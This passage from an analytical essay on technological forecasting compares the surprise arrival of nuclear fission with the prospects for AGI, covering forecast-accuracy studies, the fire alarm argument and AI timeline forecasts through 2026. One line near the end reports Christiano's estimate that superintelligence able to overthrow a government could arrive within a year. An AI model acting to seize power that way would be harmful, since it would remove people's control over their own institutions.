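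The number of jumps is therefore a poor estimate of the number of surprises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the study, suggested in a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting* that someone should check how many of the jumps surprised people at the time. That sample would still be biased, but less so than a handful of famous examples.

### A broader list of technologies

Nuño Sempere, who had contributed research on ship sizes to the study, tried to avoid its selection problem by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each technology and judged that 19 had gone through a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the fifty technologies (24%) had jumps that Sempere called big.

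AI Impacts had used a stricter test, and Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass it. That would be four technologies in fifty, or 8%, which Sempere rounded up to about 10%. The big jumps came on average 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. From this, Sempere estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year, and that a technology in general has about a 0.1% chance.

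The match with the AI Impacts figure of 0.1% is less meaningful than it looks, because AI Impacts averaged over trends chosen for their jumps, while Sempere averaged over technologies chosen without regard to jumps. Sempere's figure also depends on the date from which the wait is measured. The average wait was 1,055 years from the first mention of each technology.

Sempere admitted that a person interested in jumps is likely to see too many of them. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the fifty technologies, which allowed a partial check. Sempere had thought a big jump plausible in seven of the eight, and its more careful study had found large, clear ones in three. That is close to the proportion Sempere had guessed, though eight cases are too small a sample to show much.

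A member of the AI Impacts project raised another problem, which was that some entries on the list were much broader than others. Robotics covers hundreds of possible trends and condoms only a few, so robotics could easily contain a jump somewhere even if jumps were rare. Sempere then sorted the entries by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. The two groups had only twelve big jumps between them, so this is weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter.

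Another critic thought the whole exercise missed the point, because a historian who does enough work in the archives can make almost any development look gradual to the few specialists who followed it. The critic asked whether it was also gradual for everyone else who had to respond, and whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs. This objection seems right for questions about preparation, since a smooth trend gives people warning only if they can see it and know what it means.

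### How accurate were past forecasts?

Studies of old forecasts come closer to measuring surprise, because they compare what people expected with what happened. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) looks at predictions by Americans. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how eight experts rated a hundred predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000.

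Two later studies checked dates as well. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) assessed about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied a similar method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel.

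| Study | Years ahead | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Various | Under half | Fulfilled, or on the way |
| Albright | 33 | About 45% | A good average rating from the panel |
| Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | 38–39% | Arrived close to the forecast date |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | 14% | Arrived close to the forecast date |
| Mullins, technology only | 10 or more | 37% | Arrived close to the forecast date |
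| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | 76% on average | Existed by 2020, with credit for partial success |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of success. Fye and Mullins considered both whether a technology appeared and when, allowing an error of 30% of the forecast period. If someone predicted in 1990 that a device would appear in 2010, it had to appear between 2004 and 2016. If it arrived in 2001, the forecast counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti would have counted that forecast as a success, because they were mainly asking whether a technology would exist by a certain year.

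Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This finding supports MIRI's rule better than MIRI's own two examples do, although people mostly forecast technologies they can already describe.

Forecasters did much better with computers and communications than with other technologies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions in those fields succeeded, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Nobody forecasting atomic energy in 1938 had such a trend.

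It is less clear that forecasts get worse as they look further ahead. In Fye's study, long-range forecasts did much worse than the rest, but Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond that. The two studies used different documents, and the foundation that commissioned Mullins's study chose its documents partly for analytical rigour.

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat a random guess, but the results do not support this for expert opinion. Experts succeeded 17% of the time after Mullins removed some outliers, while a randomly chosen date would have succeeded 21% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, so the data do not show that experts were either better or worse than guessing. Nearly all the expert forecasts also came from a single 1964 report.

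Fye and Mullins both found that technologies arrived later than forecast about as often as they arrived earlier. The 1964 experts' forecasts are a partial exception. Those that came true did so about six years early on average, though some of the "predicted" devices may have existed before the experts wrote. The other two thirds had not come true at all, so the same group could be too pessimistic about the technologies that worked and too optimistic about the rest.

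### Why most of this evidence is weak

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, had hoped to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that he could learn little about this from old forecasts. Many were too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Even for precise forecasts, the figures needed to check them were sometimes missing. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts.

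The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions came true, they did well if they had given each a 50% chance, but badly if they had given each 90%. A forecaster can also get a high score by predicting only what everyone expects, and we usually can't tell how hard the predictions were because nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time.

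Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since most of them had no plan to check their results. The studies were not experiments, so no one could tell from them why one method did better than another. He was unsure how much the findings applied to his own foundation's forecasts, which covered different subjects and used different methods. He concluded only that we cannot tell from these records how well long-range forecasting works.

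Kott and Perconti checked whether predicted technologies appeared, but did not look for technologies that appeared without a prediction. They point out this gap themselves, and it is the most damaging one for judging how common sudden arrivals are. By their method, a forecaster in 1930 who correctly predicted better aeroplanes, radios and tanks but missed the atomic bomb would have got a perfect score.

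### Technologies that people expected too soon

Fusion power is the best-known technology that failed to arrive when predicted. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. He had good reason to be optimistic, because physicists understood the mechanism, had tested a hydrogen bomb, and had gone from discovering fission to building a working reactor in four years. But it took until December 2022 for an American laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers delivered to the fuel, and even then the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released.

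A fission reactor works at ordinary temperatures once the builder has enough pure material in the right arrangement. Most fusion reactors would have to hold a gas at more than 100 million degrees without letting it touch the walls, and the gas kept escaping in ways that physicists had not foreseen. In 1955 they had a sound mechanism for fusion, but no reliable estimate of whether a power station was feasible. The warning time for fission was short partly because its remaining problems turned out to be solvable with money.

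Kahn and Wiener's list contains many less famous false alarms. Among the worst-rated predictions were human hibernation lasting months or years, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The United States and the Soviet Union both showed that the last was physically possible, but it was not widely adopted because few people would accept the radioactive fallout.

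Kahn and Wiener called the hundred innovations "very likely" and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they really did expect that many to come true, because they also listed less likely innovations on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one. Those odds correspond to a probability of 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the first hundred were even more likely. Only about 45 came true, so they were very overconfident.

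A government that had prepared for everything on the list would have wasted more than half its effort. This does not show that false alarms are more common than surprises, because the only errors possible in a list of things predicted to happen are false alarms. Surprises would appear in a list of things that experts called impossible, but that list would contain no false alarms.

### What a few famous failures can show

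Ord and Yudkowsky use a few famous cases, including Rutherford's "moonshine", Fermi's "remote possibility" (which he put at 10%) and Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years, to argue that people should not rely on experts who dismiss a technology. Michael Aird replied in *Failures in technology forecasting* that even if all of these were clear errors, they would be weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because Ord and Yudkowsky probably already knew of them as examples of failure or went looking for such examples.

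The arithmetic supports him. Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. If they were right 99% of the time, a writer has 10 mistakes to choose from. If they were right half the time, there are 500. A writer who needs four examples can find them in either case, so the examples hardly help to show how often experts are right. Four dismissals drawn at random that all proved wrong would be much stronger evidence. The chance of that is one in a hundred million if experts are right 99% of the time, and one in sixteen if they are right half the time.

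Aird also noticed that several authors kept using the same few cases, and wondered whether this meant that clear failures were hard to find. The supposed limit on superconductors and the claim that nobody could clone a mammal suggest there are at least a few more, though people remember those, too, because they are striking.

Some readers thought Aird was asking for more than the argument needed. Ord's advice was to be sceptical of a technology that eminent scientists dismiss, but "not to bet our lives against it", and Aird agreed. Even if such dismissals are wrong only once in a hundred times, a precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth taking when its burden is less than a hundredth of the harm. Many precautions against a danger that could kill millions of people meet that condition.

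Kokotajlo replied that hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. Suppose history contains only about 100 technologies as important as nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. If those two took nearly the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of the most important technologies did so, however the examples were chosen. Aird said he had not thought of this and should have included it.

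Kokotajlo's 2% is a useful minimum for the share of important technologies that were surprises, but it counts only technologies that arrived. A government usually has to judge an expert's dismissal, and for that it needs to know what share of dismissed technologies ever arrive. Most of the inventions that experts have rejected, such as perpetual motion machines, never worked and never will. There is no complete list of dismissals, so nobody can calculate that share.

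The closest evidence comes from Wise, who found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Fewer than half of all predictions came true, so Americans who predicted no change probably had a poor record. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. Most of the predictions of no change were not claims that something was impossible, but their record suggests that scepticism alone does not make a forecaster reliable.

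The argument from high stakes also has a limit, because it can justify precautions against one danger but not against all the many dangers that experts think unlikely. If a government spent a hundredth of the possible harm on each of several hundred such dangers, the total would exceed the harm from any one disaster. Because experts are occasionally wrong, there is good reason to investigate a danger they have dismissed, which costs little, but expensive precautions need some evidence about that particular danger.

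### Hindsight bias

Besides selection bias in which cases people study, hindsight bias affects how they judge each case. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported experiments in which people read about an unfamiliar historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who were told the supposed outcome generally thought it had been more probable than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

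The history of fission offers many chances to make this mistake, including Ida Noddack's suggestion and John Wheeler's near miss. Hindsight also makes the sceptics look worse, because readers who know that Szilard was right about uranium easily forget that he failed with beryllium and indium.

The same bias can make a sudden arrival look gradual. To a historian who knows that the bomb worked, each step seems to lead to the next, from the discovery of the neutron to Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, then to fission and the Chicago reactor. At each step, people at the time would have seen several possible directions for research, most of which came to nothing.

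Forecasters can protect themselves by writing down a probability before they know the answer, as Fermi did when Rabi pressed him for a number. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is reliable, since an event with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. Judging reliability takes many recorded forecasts, and for technologies decades away it also takes decades of waiting. For this reason, Muehlhauser's foundation decided to keep recording its long-range forecasts, knowing it would have to wait at least ten years to check them.

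## What do these cases show about artificial intelligence?

Writers who think advanced AI could be dangerous often cite fission because it is the best-documented case of a catastrophic technology that arrived soon after leading experts had doubted it, and because a few scientists saw the danger early enough to try to do something. These writers worry mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, which would do it far better than anyone. Some use the precedent to argue that AGI could arrive with little warning, and others to argue that people should prepare long before it does. The history is better evidence for preparing early than for expecting little warning.

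### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10% of the time. He attributes this to people watching one another to learn whether it is acceptable to react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

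He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, in roughly these steps:

1. Important technologies often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people who build them. His examples are Wilbur Wright and Fermi.
2. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges from average knowledge.
3. Researchers judge difficulty by their present tools, although tools improve quickly. In 2017 he thought one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field of neural networks could do about five years earlier.
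4. Most confident claims that AGI is far away do not come from any model of how the field will progress.
5. Any sign short of AGI itself will therefore be open to dispute, and people who wait for an agreed signal will act too late.

For the fourth step, he describes asking a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached about 90% in 2019, so the prediction probably held, but only by months.

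He also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation, while a group asked about every task said 44 years. These answers are hard to reconcile, since occupations consist of tasks. The first group had already given dates for several particular jobs, which may have made their last answer later. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years with the wording of the question is not very reliable.

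The first step is the weakest. Its two examples are open to Aird's objection about selection, and Fermi's 10% estimate was about the neutrons from fission and came more than six years before the bomb. A good forecaster might also say "decades" until just before the technology arrives. Suppose a technology needs one discovery that has a 5% chance each year. The expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 years, and it is still 20 years on the day before the discovery. A forecaster could therefore be right to say "twenty years" every year, without ever warning anyone that the discovery was close.

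Before December 1938, atomic energy still depended on a discovery, that of nuclear fission. Afterwards people could see most of the work that remained, and in 1942 Vannevar Bush predicted the date of the bomb to within about half a year. So the pattern Yudkowsky describes fits technologies that still need a discovery much better than those that need only engineering.

The second step fits the history well. In April 1945 Henry Stimson told Truman that a weapon would probably be ready within four months, and no outsider could have made that forecast.

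### Russell, Ord and the Szilard story

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has used Rutherford's "moonshine" speech and Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction, often dated to the next day, to argue that nobody should assume a breakthrough won't happen. This example makes progress look faster than it was, because Szilard knew of no element that would work until fission was discovered more than five years later.

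Yudkowsky repeats another of Russell's comparisons, which does not depend on AGI arriving quickly. If astronomers detected an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that AGI is coming but thinks it is too distant to matter. It has less force against someone who doubts that AGI is coming at all, because the comparison assumes that the ship has already been detected.

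Ord warns against betting lives on experts' dismissals. He also draws a lesson from the spies at Los Alamos, summarised by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Some people propose leaving safety research until just before powerful AI exists, when researchers will know what they are dealing with. This plan would require the leading project to be far enough ahead to stop and do that work. But Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

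Thieves could use stolen AI sooner than the Soviet Union could use stolen nuclear secrets, because its spies could not steal factories. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the spread of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computers could run the model, so the nuclear precedent probably understates the problem that worries Ord.

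*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws two lessons from the story of Szilard and Fermi. People can sometimes realise before everyone else that a drastic technology is possible, and even a great expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to such changes. The page rejects the idea that every remote possibility deserves worry if it could kill us, on the grounds that the 10% chance Fermi gave a chain reaction was never remote.

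The page skips the discovery of fission between Szilard's idea of September 1933 and Fermi's reply of "Nuts!" Fermi replied in early 1939, a few weeks after physicists learned of fission, when nobody knew whether it released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. He could have argued that the fragments might not release their surplus neutrons, which answers the page's question about what physical argument he could have had. The page also describes Fermi as a sceptic almost until he built the first reactor, but in the summer of 1939 he signed a paper concluding that a chain reaction was possible in a suitable material.

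The omission most weakens the claim that Szilard saw the future, because in 1933 he had only a general idea, and he could make a strong case to Fermi only after the discovery of fission. It weakens the point about intuition less, since Fermi's 10% estimate was probably too low given what he knew.

### How far AI resembles fission

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the strategic value of both technologies. She concludes that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

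None of those uses is a forecast, so the review gives no reason to think that AGI will arrive as suddenly as the bomb did. Hatz also included only works that drew such lessons, and most of the writers presumably thought the comparison worth making before they began. More than 60 specialists who met in February 2026 found the analogy both informative and incomplete, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

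Fission was a single missing discovery, whereas modern AI has improved largely through scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. This is the most important difference for judging how much warning people will get, because scaling gives forecasters trends to extend. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length was doubling about every four months.

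Suppose a model can do three-hour tasks, and people want to know when it will manage tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.4.

That takes about 38 months if the doubling time is four months, or 52 months if it is five and a half, the forecasters' previous estimate. Nobody could have made a similar calculation for the atomic bomb in 1937.

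The calculation does not establish what a model must be able to do before it can replace programmers, let alone everyone else. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because a new model had impressed him. If the trend holds steady, this change moves the predicted date by only about six months. It matters more whether the trend will continue and whether the tasks resemble real work. AI has no equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which derived the size and effects of a bomb from physics.

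AI could still have something like a critical point. If AI systems do the research that improves their successors, each improvement might lead to others. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was whether this feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of computers before it fizzled out.

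Fermi could answer the corresponding question by measuring k in a pile too small to sustain a reaction. The nearest equivalent in AI is much cruder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This suggests that the feedback has begun at one company but does not show how far it will go.

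AI is also being developed more openly than the atomic bomb, which the American government kept secret. Private companies lead AI research and sell the results, so anyone can try a recent model. The companies also cannot hide the scale of their effort. The Federation of American Scientists puts investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

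But the companies' newest models are not public. In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased one to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the seven, so it set its model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents solved Navier–Stokes 88 hours after the first one started.

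The public heard about the solution within a few days, so outsiders lagged much less than in 1945. OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what their model could do until the rumours prompted them to try it, much as Hiroshima prompted the Soviet government to expand its bomb project.

Finally, a lump of uranium below the critical mass does not explode, while AI is useful at many levels of ability. People can watch AI improve, which gives them more warning than they had of the bomb, but at each stage they can say that the latest task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks they will often be right, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters are those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion mainly showed that a computer could play chess without general methods. He took AlphaGo's later victories at the board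 game Go more seriously, because its methods were more general.

### AI forecasts and what happened

Most early forecasters of artificial intelligence, whose predictions Muehlhauser (2016) collected, were too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development of science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years and another 32% within fifty, so nearly three fifths of them were too early.

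Muehlhauser warns that people often exaggerate this optimism. Marvin Minsky denied having made the most notorious prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought AI still needed discoveries that money could not buy. He said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take five to 500 years.

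Recent forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have been too cautious. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a chance of about 8% that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A Google model reached the gold standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, although both had thought it unlikely. Google's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier, so there had been some warning.

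The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a separate question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had stricter terms and only 17 forecasters. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the outcome on 8 September 2026. The forecast about software tasks comes from LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

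| Forecast | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: about 8% (Christiano), at least 16% (Yudkowsky) | Early 2022 | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 (LEAP experts) | August–September 2025 | Solved in September 2026 |
| AI solves one alone and a journal publishes the proof: median of December 2035 (Metaculus) | Question opened October 2024 | Solved in September 2026 |
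| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | 2024 | Did not happen |

An event given a 10% chance can happen without proving the forecast wrong, but the experts' reasons can be checked. Many of those who gave low figures pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is about 4% a year, or 8% over two years, so the panel's 10% left little room for AI to make a difference by 2027. Some also counted the two years that must pass before anyone can receive the prize, a delay unrelated to what AI can do. Others did misjudge AI, arguing that such problems need deep new concepts that current AI could not produce.

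LEAP also records two public statements from 2025. In January the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within eighteen months. In June the president of the Clay Institute, which offers the prizes, said that AI was nowhere near making a serious contribution to any of the problems. A different company produced the solution fifteen months after the June statement. The head of DeepMind, who was inside a leading project, had been much closer on the date.

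Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when he scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. This supports Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people. But company leaders have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, so they might have made similar forecasts when progress was slow.

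### Who changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about the pace of AI progress in eleven months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He doubted that AI was close to learning as people do, because companies were still training each skill into it separately. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

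Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel more than anything else. He says models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but won Olympiad gold in 2025 and solved a Millennium problem in 2026. He quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. This is plausible for small improvements to existing methods, but less convincing if AGI still needs an idea as new as fission was in 1938.

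Erdil has also shortened his forecast, though he remains more cautious. In 2025 he told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. By November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040. He also saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, twice the 10% that Fermi called a remote possibility. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

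Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have revised their forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, reports that he and Eli Lifland pushed their dates later during 2025 and brought them forward in early 2026. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By November, after METR's estimate for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters who revise in both directions are at least responding to evidence, but after changing their dates this much in three months, they may change them again.

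The LEAP panel moved much less. The institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this by 2050 if it happened at all. The median superforecaster said 2047. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

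The survey closed on 11 May 2026, four months before the Navier–Stokes result, so the panel could not have taken that result into account. But it did have some early evidence, because three days before the survey closed, a new model nearly reached the level the experts expected for the end of the year.

In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey.

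### Has anything worked as a fire alarm?

There is a good case that an alarm of the kind Yudkowsky described went off in the autumn of 2026. Such an alarm makes it acceptable to act, and by November people could say that AGI was close without looking foolish. Patel, who had argued that AGI was a long way off, publicly changed his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano called for a pause in frontier research and gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Major news outlets covered the Navier–Stokes result, so people who followed AI knew that others had heard about it too.

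In 2017 Yudkowsky described a possible future in which a flood of papers solved fundamental problems faster and faster, until even sober sceptics suggested that AGI might be fifteen years away. He called the scenario implausibly specific, but 2026 looked much like it. Erdil's median forecast of 2040 was then fourteen years away.

Other people who saw the same events drew different conclusions. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were learning little from OpenAI's solution. Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, quoted a mathematician who compared the solution to Deep Blue's victory, which Yudkowsky had cited as a sign that people could explain away. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, discussed a reader who uses AI at work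 every day and wrote, "this is not what I am seeing at all". Yudkowsky had expected people to judge by their own experience of the tools.

As of late 2026, there is also no agreement about what to do. Christiano wants a pause, while Erdil thinks it is too early for one. Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right policy for that situation. If they would then feel comfortable acting, other people's opinions are holding them back, rather than the uncertain date.

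By Yudkowsky's definition the answer is therefore no, although the social barrier is much lower than he expected at this stage. But the definition is so strict that even Hiroshima might not meet it. After the bombing, everyone knew that atomic bombs existed, and governments seriously discussed proposals that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. One was the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies Hatz reviews.

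Smaller warnings can work. When US security agencies warned about weak encryption in December 2026, they did not need everyone to agree on how serious the danger was, because they had the authority to tell the operators of sensitive networks to act and replacement encryption was ready. Similarly, people leave a building when they hear a fire alarm partly because they have practised leaving and know where the exits are.
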